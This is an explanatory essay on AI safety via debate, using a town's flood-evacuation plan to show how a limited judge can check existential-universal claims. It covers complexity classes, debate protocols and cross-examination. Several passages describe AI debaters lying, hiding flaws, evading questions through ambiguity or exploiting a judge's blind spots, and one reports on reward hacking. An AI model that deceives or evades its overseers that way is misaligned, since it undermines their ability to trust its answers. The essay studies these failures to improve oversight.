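# Debate and existential-universal questions: how a limited human judge can check the claim that some answer survives every objection

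## Questions that ask for an answer no objection can defeat

An existential-universal question asks whether there is an answer that survives every possible objection. Such questions come up when people must commit to a choice before they learn what will go wrong. For example, a town on a river wants an evacuation plan that gets everybody out whichever roads flood. A manufacturer wants a program that fits on a small device and returns the right output on every input.

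Logicians write "there exists" as ∃ and "for all" as ∀, so both questions take the form

∃x ∀y H(x, y)

or, in words, "is there an x such that for every y the check H(x, y) passes?" For the town, x is a plan and y is a set of flooded roads. H follows each district's route on the map and passes the plan if every route stays dry and reaches high ground. For the manufacturer, x is the text of a program, y is an input, and H runs the program on that input and compares the result with the specification. An x that someone offers as proof that a suitable answer exists is a witness. A y on which the offered x fails is a counterexample. (Somebody who already has a program and wonders whether it is right on every input is asking only the second half, ∀y H(x, y). The ∃ enters when the program is still to be found.)

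H also needs a rule for objections that should not count, because no plan works if every road floods at once. H therefore passes the plan automatically whenever y is a flood the town has ruled out as too unlikely to plan for.

### The judge as a quick procedure

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably assess unaided. The overseer needs a way to use small judgements they can make to answer a large question they cannot answer directly.

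*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranged tasks by how well a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. A person may be unable to make a robot do a backflip with awkward controls, but can see whether the robot has done one. Tasks are harder still to judge when an answer can have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice without help. The paper proposed handling these tasks through debate, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge.

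To analyse the proposal, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. H can read one plan and one flood and decide whether the plan copes, but it doesn't have time to check every flood. The analysis limits only the judge and gives the AI systems unlimited computing power. H is an idealisation because it never tires, is never swayed by eloquent wording, and always returns the same verdict on the same pair, whereas human judges can't be relied on to do the same. Irving and colleagues offer the analysis as a source of intuition about human judges.

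### Plans, objections and the order of the quantifiers

Suppose the town has four candidate plans, A to D, and four possible floods, which serve as objections 1 to 4. H then gives sixteen verdicts, one for each pairing of a plan with a flood.

Table 1: one plan survives

| | Objection 1 | Objection 2 | Objection 3 | Objection 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Plan B | pass | fail | pass | pass |
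| Plan C | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Plan D | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Table 2: no plan survives

| | Objection 1 | Objection 2 | Objection 3 | Objection 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Plan B | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Plan C | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Plan D | fail | pass | pass | pass |

In Table 1 the answer to the town's question is yes, because plan C passes against every objection. In Table 2 the answer is no, because every plan fails against at least one objection. The tables differ only in the cell for plan C against objection 4, so an inspector who had checked the other fifteen cells would still not know whether the town has a safe plan.

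Table 2 also shows why the order of the quantifiers matters. Plan A handles objections 1, 2 and 4, and plan B handles objection 3, so ∀y ∃x H(x, y), "for every objection there is a plan that passes", is true of Table 2. But ∃x ∀y H(x, y) is false of it, because no single plan handles every objection. The order determines whether the choice of x can depend on y. The plans in Table 2 are enough if the town can wait to see which roads are under water and then announce a plan over the radio, but not if it must print one plan on leaflets in the spring.

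∃∀ implies ∀∃, because a plan that copes with everything is available whatever happens. The converse is false, as Table 2 shows, but it is easy to assume in conversation. A consultant who answers each objection to plan A with "in that case we would use plan B", and each objection to plan B with "in that case we would use plan A", may be right every time and still have no single plan for the town to print that works in every case.

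Sixteen checks are easy for anyone. But if a plan consists of forty yes-or-no decisions, and a flood can leave each of forty roads open or closed, then x and y are each 40 bits long. There are 2^40 plans, about 1.1 trillion, and up to 2^40 objections to each. Any one pair still takes one check. A judge who needs a second for each check would take about 35,000 years to finish one plan's row. A computer that makes a billion checks a second could finish that row in under twenty minutes, but would need about 38 million years for the whole table, and each further bit in x or y doubles the work.

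The table is large because it covers combinations. If only one road could flood at a time, forty roads would give forty objections, and the judge could check a plan's whole row in less than a minute. The "for all" becomes hard to check when objections, like plans, are built from many small parts that vary independently.

### What a witness settles and what a counterexample settles

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. P contains the questions that a quick procedure can answer, where "quick" means polynomial-time. NP contains the questions of the form ∃x H(x), where a "yes" has a witness that can be checked quickly. For example, suppose a host has a long list of acquaintances, many of them feuding, and wonders whether he can invite twelve people, no two of whom are feuding. Finding them may take a lot of work, but checking a proposed list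 of twelve is easy. coNP contains the questions of the form ∀y H(y), where a quick check can confirm a "no". "Does every group of thirteen include a feud?" is such a question, because a single group of thirteen without a feud shows that the answer is no.

Σ₂P (read "sigma-two-P") is the class of questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(x, y). Strictly, H also takes the question itself as input, here the town's map, and the lengths of x and y must be bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. Σ₂P contains NP, which is the case where H doesn't depend on y, and coNP, where H doesn't depend on x.

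One witness proves a "there exists" claim and one counterexample refutes a "for all" claim, but neither is enough when a question combines the two. If somebody names plan C, the judge still has to check C's whole row, which is a coNP question. If somebody produces a flood that defeats plan C, the judge has eliminated one plan and learned nothing about the rest. A full refutation needs a counterexample for every plan. The "no" of Table 2 requires four failures, one in each row, and at 40 bits it would require about a trillion.

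The difference between Σ₂P and NP is easier to see with an imaginary black box that determines whether a given plan has a counterexample. With this box, the town's question would become an ordinary search for a witness, since the judge could check the named plan by consulting the box. Arora and Barak (2007) prove a general version of this in *Computational Complexity*. They show that Σ₂P is exactly the class NP becomes when its checking procedure can use a box that answers NP questions, without counting the time the box takes.

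Their textbook introduces the class with a question much like the host's: is the largest peaceful group exactly twelve? A "yes" needs a peaceful group of twelve and assurance that no peaceful group of thirteen exists, and there seems to be no short certificate that provides both. This is still a relatively simple case of Σ₂P. A peaceful group of thirteen would refute the claim whichever twelve names the host had written down, so the question splits into an NP question and a coNP question that can be answered separately. The town's question does not split this way, because the right objection depends on the plan. Objection 3 defeats plan A but not plan B, so nobody can choose the right objection without knowing which plan has been proposed.

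### A question as hard as any of its kind

Some questions in Σ₂P are provably as hard as any other in the class. These questions are called Σ₂P-complete, which means that every other question in Σ₂P can be translated quickly into any one of them. A quick method for answering one complete question would therefore give a quick method for answering every question in Σ₂P.

A standard example comes from circuit design. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of terms joined by "or", where each term joins variables or their negations by "and". *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2008), a catalogue of more than 80 complete problems from the second level upwards, includes the problem of deciding, given a DNF formula φ and a number k, whether φ has an equivalent DNF formula of size at most k. Size counts every occurrence of a variable or a negated variable.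 The witness is the shorter formula. An objection assigns true or false to each variable, and it succeeds if the two formulas then have different truth values.

The formula "(a and b) or (a and not b) or (not a and b)" has size six. The formula "a or b" has size two and agrees with it on all four assignments, so for k = 2 the answer is yes. No formula of size one is equivalent to the original, because "a" fails when only b is true, "b" fails when only a is true, and "not a" and "not b" both fail when a and b are true. Yet on any given assignment some formula of size one does agree with the original, because "a" and "not a" always take opposite values, so one of them must match. This is the same pattern as in Table 2. A person can check all this on paper for two variables, but forty variables give 2^40 assignments to check for each candidate.

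*The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants* (Umans, 2001) proves that this problem is Σ₂P-complete. *The complexity of formula minimization* (Buchfuhrer, 2008) dates the result to 1998, more than two decades after circuit minimisation helped inspire the definition of these classes in the early 1970s. According to the catalogue, it is just as hard to guarantee a formula within a factor of about n^(1/4) of the shortest, where n is the size of the original.

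Many problems besides formula minimisation have this form. Grüne and Wulf (2023), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*, showed that a large family of NP-complete problems (the hardest in NP) become Σ₂P-complete when an adversary is added. In one such problem, clique interdiction, Alice may delete a limited number of points from a network, and Bob then looks for a clique, a group of points that are all linked to one another. The question is whether Alice can prevent Bob from finding a clique of a given size. Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, extended the method to longer sequences of moves, which some planning problems need. If the town could revise part of its plan after seeing the flood, for example, the question would be whether some first decision allows a suitable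 correction after any flood, which has three quantifiers (∃∀∃).

Completeness describes the worst case, and instances met in practice can be easier. Buchfuhrer notes that circuit designers routinely minimise fairly large formulas with heuristics. But the difficulty also arises outside theory, and Grüne and Wulf cite a problem from social choice theory with a very small input that was posed as a public challenge in 2016 and was still unsolved when they wrote.

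How much of this difficulty is unavoidable depends on whether P, NP and Σ₂P are three different classes. Complexity theorists believe they are, but nobody has proved it. The evidence is mostly a long record of failed attempts to find fast algorithms. Beame (2024), in *CSE599 Spring 2024 Notes*, observes that after more than fifty years of effort, the best algorithms for NP-complete problems barely improve on brute force in the worst case. Arora and Barak give a short argument that if P and NP were equal, all three classes would be equal. For a fixed plan, "does some flood defeat it?" is an NP question, so a quick procedure D could answer it. The town's question would then become "is there a plan for which D answers no?", which is also an NP question, so the judge could answer it quickly and alone.

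The weaker condition NP = coNP would be enough to make Σ₂P equal NP. Every true statement of the form "no flood defeats plan C" would then have a short proof that H could check. Whoever proposed plan C could attach the proof, and the judge would not need anyone to search for a flood that defeats the plan.

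## A debate of two moves: one answer, one objection, one check

The town's judge can check one plan against one flood, but doesn't have time to check the whole table. In a debate, two AI systems do the searching and the judge checks only one cell. In the shortest version that Irving and colleagues describe, a system called Alice reads the question q and names an answer x. Her opponent, Bob, reads q and x and names an objection y. The judge then evaluates H(q, x, y), which is the check H with the question included as an input. Alice wins if x passes, and Bob wins if it fails.

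The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither can gain by helping the other. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the first player's payoff in any debate is the probability that the judge decides in her favour, and the second player's is one minus that probability. H always returns the same verdict on the same inputs, so here the probability is either 1 or 0.

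For the town with forty decisions and forty roads, the judge's work falls from 2^80 checks to one. Alice still has to find a plan and Bob a flood, but in the analysis both have unlimited computing power.

### Why best play gives the right answer

If some plan passes against every objection, Alice can name it and win whatever Bob says. If there is no such plan, every plan fails against at least one objection, so Bob can win by answering Alice's plan with an objection that defeats it. Therefore, if both players play as well as possible, Alice wins exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) is true.

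The same result fits in one expression. Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Bob looks along the row Alice has chosen and picks the lowest value in it, and Alice, knowing this, picks the row whose lowest value is highest. The outcome is

max_x min_y H(q, x, y)

which is 1 if some row contains only passes and 0 otherwise.

In Table 1, Alice names plan C, and Bob loses whichever of the four objections he raises. If she named plan A instead, Bob would reply with objection 3 and win. In Table 2, Bob can beat every plan, using objection 3 against plan A, 2 against B, 4 against C and 1 against D. Alice scores zero with all four plans, so she has no reason to prefer one to another. A plan that fails in one flood out of a trillion gets her the same score as a plan that fails in all of them. A town that would accept less than complete safety has to put that into the question, for example by asking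 for a plan that works whenever at most three roads flood.

Logicians read quantifiers as moves in a game long before anyone proposed training AI systems this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* traces the idea to Leon Henkin and Jaakko Hintikka in the mid-twentieth century, and notes that in 1898 C. S. Peirce was already explaining "every" and "some" by who chooses the object. In Hintikka's version, a player named ∃ chooses for each "there exists" and a player named ∀ chooses for each "for all". A sentence is true exactly when player ∃ has a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does. Winning one play shows much less, since the opponent may have played badly.

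### The rungs below the two-move game

Irving and colleagues place the two-move game in a hierarchy where each level pairs a class of questions with a way of training an AI system.

Table 3: from the judge alone to a two-move debate

| What the judge does | Form of the question | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question alone | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| Checks one system's answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
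| Checks one system's answer against another system's objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |

In supervised learning, a system learns to reproduce answers that people supply. For example, a town official could judge for each of many maps whether a safe plan exists, and the system would learn to give the same verdicts. It might do slightly better than the official, because training can average out random errors such as slips of attention, but if officials regularly overlook some danger, the system will too.

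In reinforcement learning the system proposes answers and learns from the scores they receive. It can find plans that no official would have thought of, provided that the official can recognise a good plan. In the town's case the official can't, because the check H(q, x) would have to cover a plan's whole row at once, and nobody knows a quick way to do that. In practice the official would try the few floods that come to mind, and the system would learn to produce plans that cope with those floods.

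Once Bob is added, Alice can no longer win with a plan that handles only the familiar floods, because Bob gains by naming one the official has not thought of. The official only has to recognise the danger when Bob points it out. Longer debates reach further classes in the hierarchy. Irving and colleagues call the whole hierarchy an analogy, and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in these classes. They argue that the judge's limits need not be what holds the systems back.

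Bob is needed mainly during training. Irving and colleagues note that after training, people can ask for an answer without running a debate. The town would then print Alice's plan without hearing an objection. So training must make Alice's answers reliable on their own. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore defines a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

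### What a reader can learn from one transcript

The map determines whether the town has a safe plan, even if nobody debates it. The proof above shows that, as long as H is exact, the player proposing a plan wins under best play exactly when a safe plan exists. A transcript records only one plan, one flood and one verdict. The proof doesn't justify inferring from a transcript whether a safe plan exists, though people easily make that inference.

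The transcript "plan C, objection 1, pass" can come from either table. In Table 1, Bob could have produced it by playing perfectly, because no objection defeats plan C and he had nothing to gain by choosing one over another. In Table 2, he could have produced it by carelessly missing objection 4. The judge therefore can't tell from the transcript which table the town is in, and has learned directly only that plan C survived the one flood Bob raised. To conclude anything about the other floods, the judge has to know something about how well Bob plays.

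In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes said that a transcript in which one debater appears to win is evidence for that debater's answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms.

How much a pass should raise the judge's confidence depends on how often Bob finds a fatal flood when there is one. Suppose he does so nine times out of ten, and the judge initially thinks a proposed plan is as likely to be safe as not. If the plan passes, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If Bob instead names floods at random, and an unsafe plan fails in only one of its 2^40 floods, a pass leaves the probability at almost exactly one half. For the 91% figure to hold, Bob must also find flaws nine times out of ten in the unsafe plans that Alice actually offers. She gains by finding unsafe plans whose flaws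 he overlooks, so his success rate on plans drawn at random may be higher than his rate on hers.

When Bob wins, the plan Alice named is certainly unsafe, regardless of Bob's skill. But a safe plan may still exist. In Table 1, for example, a careless Alice could have named plan A and overlooked plan C. Her loss is evidence for "no" only to the extent that she would have found a safe plan if there were one.

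Irving and colleagues therefore want the debaters to be roughly equal in strength, since an Alice who is much stronger than Bob might tell lies that he can't refute. They suggest giving both debaters the same network weights, so that one model plays against itself. But finding a flood that defeats a given plan may be much harder than writing a plan that looks safe, in which case two equally able players would still produce misleading passes.

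The false answer can also win under best play if the rules put the burden of proof on the wrong debater. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge, who then works out a probability. Suppose the question is whether all ten bridges in a county are sound. They are, but the judge initially gives each bridge an even chance of being sound, and each debater may reveal only five facts. The honest debater reveals that five of the bridges are sound, and the opponent reveals only unrelated facts. Five bridges are still unknown, so the judge puts the probability that all ten are sound at 1/32, and the false answer wins although neither debater made a mistake.

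In a two-move debate about the same bridges, Alice would claim that all ten are sound and Bob would have to name one that isn't. The judge would inspect that bridge and find it sound, so Alice would win. Any objection Bob fails to make counts in Alice's favour, whereas in Kovařík and Carey's model every bridge that nobody mentions counts against her. They suggest a similar remedy, letting debaters make broad claims that the opponent can try to falsify. The remedy saves the judge nine inspections, but the verdict is now only as reliable as Bob's search for an unsound bridge.

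### When the true answer is "no"

Somebody who says that no plan works is claiming that every plan has a flood that defeats it, or

∀x ∃y not-H(q, x, y)

A debater defending this claim must be able to answer any plan, so they have to hear the plan first. In Hintikka's games, negating a sentence makes the two players swap roles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In any game of this kind with a fixed maximum length, exactly one player has a winning strategy, so either the debater who says "yes" or the debater who says "no" can force a win.

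The order of the debate therefore has to depend on Alice's answer. If she answers "yes", she names a plan and Bob attacks it. If she answers "no", Bob names a plan and she attacks it. Suppose Alice spoke first in both cases. In Table 2 she would truthfully answer "no" and have to open with an objection, say objection 3. Bob would reply with plan B, which passes against objection 3, and the true answer would lose. Speaking first, she could win only if a single objection defeated every plan, which is a stronger claim than her answer that each plan fails against some objection.

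Letting the players move simultaneously doesn't help either. Irving and colleagues mention simultaneous statements as a possible way to remove any unfair advantage of going first or second. Suppose that in Table 2 Alice writes down a plan and Bob writes down an objection, and neither sees the other's choice. Each plan fails against a different objection, so if Alice chooses a plan at random, Bob will pick the objection that defeats it only one time in four. She would win three-quarters of the debates even though the town has no safe plan.

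Kovařík and Carey give the general inequality behind these examples:

max_x min_y H(q, x, y) ≤ min_y max_x H(q, x, y)

On the left Bob chooses second, and on the right Alice does. Each does at least as well moving second as moving first. Based on this, Kovařík and Carey propose a rule of thumb that if reversing the order of the arguments changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. This is a sensible warning for a question such as how far away the Moon is, where the truth does not depend on who speaks first. It does not suit the town's question. Bob moves second there because the flood comes after the town has printed its leaflets, and taking away his advantage would replace the question with an easier one.

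For some questions, such as the host's question about his acquaintances, it makes no difference which debater speaks first. If there is a peaceful group of thirteen, it defeats any list the host offers. If there is no peaceful group of twelve, any list he offers contains a feud and fails without an objection. In either case, the debater who says "no" could safely speak first. Complexity theorists call the class of questions with this property S₂P, and it lies inside Σ₂P.

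The two-move game also requires Bob to object even to a perfect plan. Irving and colleagues tried to avoid this in their fuller version of debate, where both debaters begin by stating an answer and may give the same one, so nobody has to argue for a falsehood. A bad objection does no harm when the judge is an exact procedure, because Bob loses, but a human judge might be fooled by it.

### When an objection needs its own answer

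Once the debaters have named a plan and a flood, the town's judge can decide the debate by tracing the routes, and nothing either debater could add would change the result. Most arguments between people are harder to settle. Irving and colleagues give the example of the question "Where should I go on vacation?", to which Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali".

If the judge can reliably say which of any two destinations is better, this debate needs no further moves. Here x is Alice's destination, y is a rival, and H passes x unless the judge prefers y. Alice can win only by naming a destination that has no better rival, and the judge makes only one comparison, however long the list of destinations is. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones for an AI system to answer. Amplification would need a number of levels that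 grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, or about ten levels for a knockout contest among a thousand.

But the judge in the example can't compare the two places reliably. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead after two moves. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge goes back to preferring Bali. The judge may have felt certain at each stage, but the next remark overturned the verdict. For this reason, Irving and colleagues end a debate when a debater resigns because it doesn't believe anything more it could say would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

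Bob's objection counts only if Alice has no good rebuttal to it, so the claim becomes that there is an x such that for every y there is a rebuttal z. Bob's remark about the expedited service adds a fourth quantifier. The town avoids this problem because H already disregards the floods it has ruled out. Where nobody has listed what to disregard, the debaters have to argue about whether an objection is fair, which takes more than two moves.

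Alice may rebut an objection, but she may not change her answer. If she responds to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Irving and colleagues say Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The consultant who kept switching between plan A and plan B would lose under this rule. Without it, Alice could choose a new x for each y, and the judge would hear evidence for ∀∃ when the question was ∃∀.

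*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) tells the same story with more of its possible branches. In one branch, the debater for Alaska objects that Bali is too hot, and the debater for Bali replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The debater for Alaska then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but its opponent points out that it is January, so Bali wins again. The judge hears only one branch. But if the debater for Alaska is good at predicting which arguments will succeed, it would have used a winning argument if it had one, so its loss over the passport is evidence that it would also have lost over the weather. If it predicts badly, the judge has learned only that the passport objection fails.

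### The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues say the usefulness of debate depends on their central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the town example, Alice lies if she says a plan is safe when some flood defeats it. Bob refutes her by finding such a flood and showing the judge that the plan fails.

The proof about best play doesn't depend on this claim. If Bob can search without limit and the judge evaluates H exactly, a false "yes" always loses, however hard the fatal flood is to find. The central claim is about debaters with limited search and human judges, and no theorem guarantees it for them. It could fail for the town, because Alice may need very little effort to write a plausible plan with one hidden flaw, while Bob has a trillion floods to go through unless he can work out from the plan where to look.

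Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, and they ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that could see only six pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and on 74.4% when the liar could win by getting the judge to settle on any wrong digit. Lying was harder than refuting a lie in this game, and fixing the lie in advance, as Alice must fix her x, made it harder. But the programs couldn't misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by selecting what to show.

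The evidence from language models is more mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. This supports the central claim to the extent that those beliefs are true. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs got higher quality ratings, especially for clarity and relevance.

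*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when Alice had given a flawed derivation, persuading the judge to adopt the true solution appeared considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the scoring instead of a person.) The two-move game spares Bob the harder task, since he needs only a counterexample, not a better plan. But exploiting a fallible judge's blind spots is also easier to learn, and it could win him debates against sound plans.

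Much therefore depends on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may magnify a judge's existing abilities, correcting the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and worsening those of weaker judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a difference of roughly this kind. The experimenters recorded each judge's beliefs before the debate to separate the debate's effect from what the judge already knew. Judges who started out less confident gained more from the debate.

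## What more rounds, one prover or cross-examination can reach

If the town can correct part of its plan once the water rises, the question becomes ∃∀∃, and Alice needs a third move to name the correction. Each extra quantifier takes one more move. Debates with a fixed number of moves k decide exactly the questions at the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and coNP at the first level and Σ₂P at the second. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits this result essentially to Stockmeyer and Wrathall, who both published in 1976.

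The number of moves may also grow with the question, as long as it stays below a fixed power of the question's length. Such debates decide exactly the questions in PSPACE, those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Chandra and Stockmeyer proved this in 1976 and published a joint paper with Kozen in 1981. Irving and colleagues applied the result to AI systems, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites it among the guarantees that make debate appealing in theory.

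The easy half of the proof shows that a computer with limited memory can find out who wins a debate under best play. It goes through every possible transcript, storing only one at a time. The other half turns any computation with limited memory into a debate. A computer with 40 bits of memory has at most 2^40 states, so within that many steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. Suppose Alice claims that it ends on "yes". She writes down what the memory holds halfway through, and Bob says which half of the run contains an error. Alice then writes down what it holds halfway through that half, and so on. After forty halvings they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the computation involves no chance.

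### Counting primes by halving the dispute

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the number of primes in a range. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge makes her give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. Two correct counts would add up to six, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it.

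Table 4: a false count of the primes up to 16

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

Alice now claims that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have kept disputing the half that contained it. If she had said six at the start, she could have given a true count for every half, and Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

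To check a count of the primes up to 2^40, the judge does forty additions and tests whether one number is prime. Irving and colleagues report that the best known way to count primes of up to n bits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so every two extra bits double the work of counting but add only two rounds to the debate.

Counting also helps with a weakness of the two-move game, where a plan that fails in one flood out of a trillion scores no better than one that always fails. The town could ask instead for a plan that fails in at most a thousand of the 2^40 floods. Alice would name a plan and the number of floods in which it fails. She would then split that number between floods with the first road open and floods with it closed, and Bob would choose which half to dispute. After forty splits only one flood is left, and the judge checks the plan against it as before.

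Whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length is also a PSPACE question. For Go with a cap on the number of turns, Alice and Bob can settle it by playing the game. The judge has to know the rules and count the score, but doesn't need to understand why any move is good.

### One prover and random questions

All these debates depend on Bob, but an interactive proof needs only one prover. The judge doesn't trust the prover and asks them questions chosen partly at random. Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved in 1992 that every question in PSPACE has such a proof, a result known as IP = PSPACE. Drucker describes an interactive proof as a debate in which the second player's moves are random strings. If the answer is "yes", the prover can convince the judge every time. If it is "no", no prover succeeds with a probability above one half, and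 ten independent runs reduce that limit to below one in a thousand.

These figures hold for any prover, however clever. An interactive proof uses the judge's random choices to find flaws. A debate relies on Bob to find them, so the worse he is at this, the less informative a pass is.

Suppose, for example, that a prover claims four assignments of true and false make "a or b" true, when only three do. The judge writes 1 for true and 0 for false and turns the formula into the arithmetic expression a + b − ab. Adding its values at b = 0 and b = 1 gives a + 1, a straight line in a whose values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to the correct count, 3. To support her count, the prover must supply a line whose two values add up to 4, such as 2a + 1.

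With two variables the judge could work out the true line, but with forty it would take too long. So the judge picks a random number for a, say 5, and asks the prover to defend her line's value there, which is 11. The true value is 6. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so if the judge picks from 101 numbers, the prover has at most one chance in 101 of being left with a true claim. The arithmetic wraps round at a prime, here 101, which keeps the numbers short. For each remaining variable, the prover supplies a new line or curve and the judge picks another random number. When every variable has a number, the judge evaluates the formula once. Shamir's proof handles "for all" by multiplying values together and "there exists" by a similar formula, with extra steps that keep the curves simple.

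### When the check is a person

At the end of the interactive proof, the judge has to evaluate H on numbers such as 5 and 37, although its inputs are normally 0 or 1. The judge can do this in the manufacturer's case, where H is a program with known code that the judge can convert into arithmetic. But if the town's H is a resident's opinion on whether elderly people could manage the routes, the judge can't evaluate it this way, because nobody can say whether they would manage if the first road had the value 5 and the second 37.

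A person's judgement is in this respect a black box, since one can put a question to it and get a verdict, but there is no formula to rewrite. For this reason, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) both model human judgement as an oracle O. The first paper points out, citing 1994 papers by Chang and colleagues and by Fortnow, that IP = PSPACE is false once computations may consult a black box, so the problem is not limited to one method of proof.

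A single prover fails with some black boxes. Suppose the resident would pass plan C in all 2^40 floods, and the prover can convince the judge of this. Now suppose one verdict, at a flood chosen at random, is changed to a fail. The prover can still send the messages she would have sent before. If the judge asks the resident about a million floods, the chance of hitting the changed one is less than one in a million. The judge will therefore accept the false claim almost as often as the true one.

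When Bob takes part, the judge needs to ask only one question, because Bob names the changed flood. The proof that best play gives the right answer uses only the verdicts H returns, not how H produces them, so it holds for every black box, as does the corresponding proof for debates with many moves.

Real people's verdicts follow patterns. Someone who approves a plan for one flood will usually approve it for a slightly milder one, and the black-box theorem does not rule out a single-prover protocol that uses these patterns. Unlike a debate, though, such a protocol would need an account of which patterns hold.

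### If both debaters must move in secret

Debaters who write down their moves without seeing each other's can settle only the questions in S₂P, a class that Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram introduced in the 1990s. The host's question about his acquaintances is in this class. For each question in S₂P, there is a quick check H such that, in every case, either some plan passes against every objection or some single objection defeats every plan. The honest debater can therefore write down a winning move without knowing what the other will do.

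In Table 2 each objection defeats only one plan, so Bob has to see the plan before he can choose his objection. If a bridge were the only way out of the town, a flood that swept it away would defeat every plan, and Bob could write down that objection in advance.

Cai proved in 2001 that S₂P is not very far above NP. A quick procedure that uses random numbers and a box that answers NP questions can decide every question in S₂P without ever answering wrongly. The procedure keeps a list of objections, empty at first. In each round it draws a random sample of the plans that survive the whole list, and uses the box to look for an objection that defeats every plan in the sample. If there is none, no objection defeats all plans, so the answer must be "yes". Otherwise, the procedure adds the objection it found to the list, which probably eliminates at least half of the surviving plans. If no plans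 are left, the answer is "no". Starting from 2^40 plans, about forty rounds are enough to eliminate them all.

The procedure could give the wrong answer for Table 2 in the first round. If its sample contains plans A and B, no objection defeats both, so it would answer "yes". Complexity theorists don't expect anyone to repair this for all of Σ₂P, because such a repair would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. So if the usual conjectures are right, letting Bob read the plan before he objects makes the debate more powerful.

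### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

When people tried longer debates, the new difficulty was evasion by the dishonest side. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI held between human debaters, mostly on short, confusing physics problems. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. In free-form debates, the dishonest side often avoided challenges by ignoring questions or pretending not to understand them. When the team made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, much as in the counting of primes, the dishonest side used ambiguity to avoid them.

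Their example is also about primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and the dispute narrows to a claim of five primes up to 10, when there are four. Suppose the debater splits these five into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is correct, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the split counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the split counts nothing twice, but the second count is wrong. A debater who can wait to hear whether the opponent attacks the split or the count will choose the meaning that makes the attacked part correct.

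Cross-examination takes this choice away. A debater can pick any earlier statement and question a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement. The copy has no record of what happened later, so it can't fit its answer to the attack. In the example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in symbols, and the copy answers "more than 5 and at most 10". The honest debater therefore attacks the second count, and can quote the answer if the opponent later tries the other meaning. If the copies answer inconsistently, the honest debater can ask the same question several times and show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater chooses to quote.

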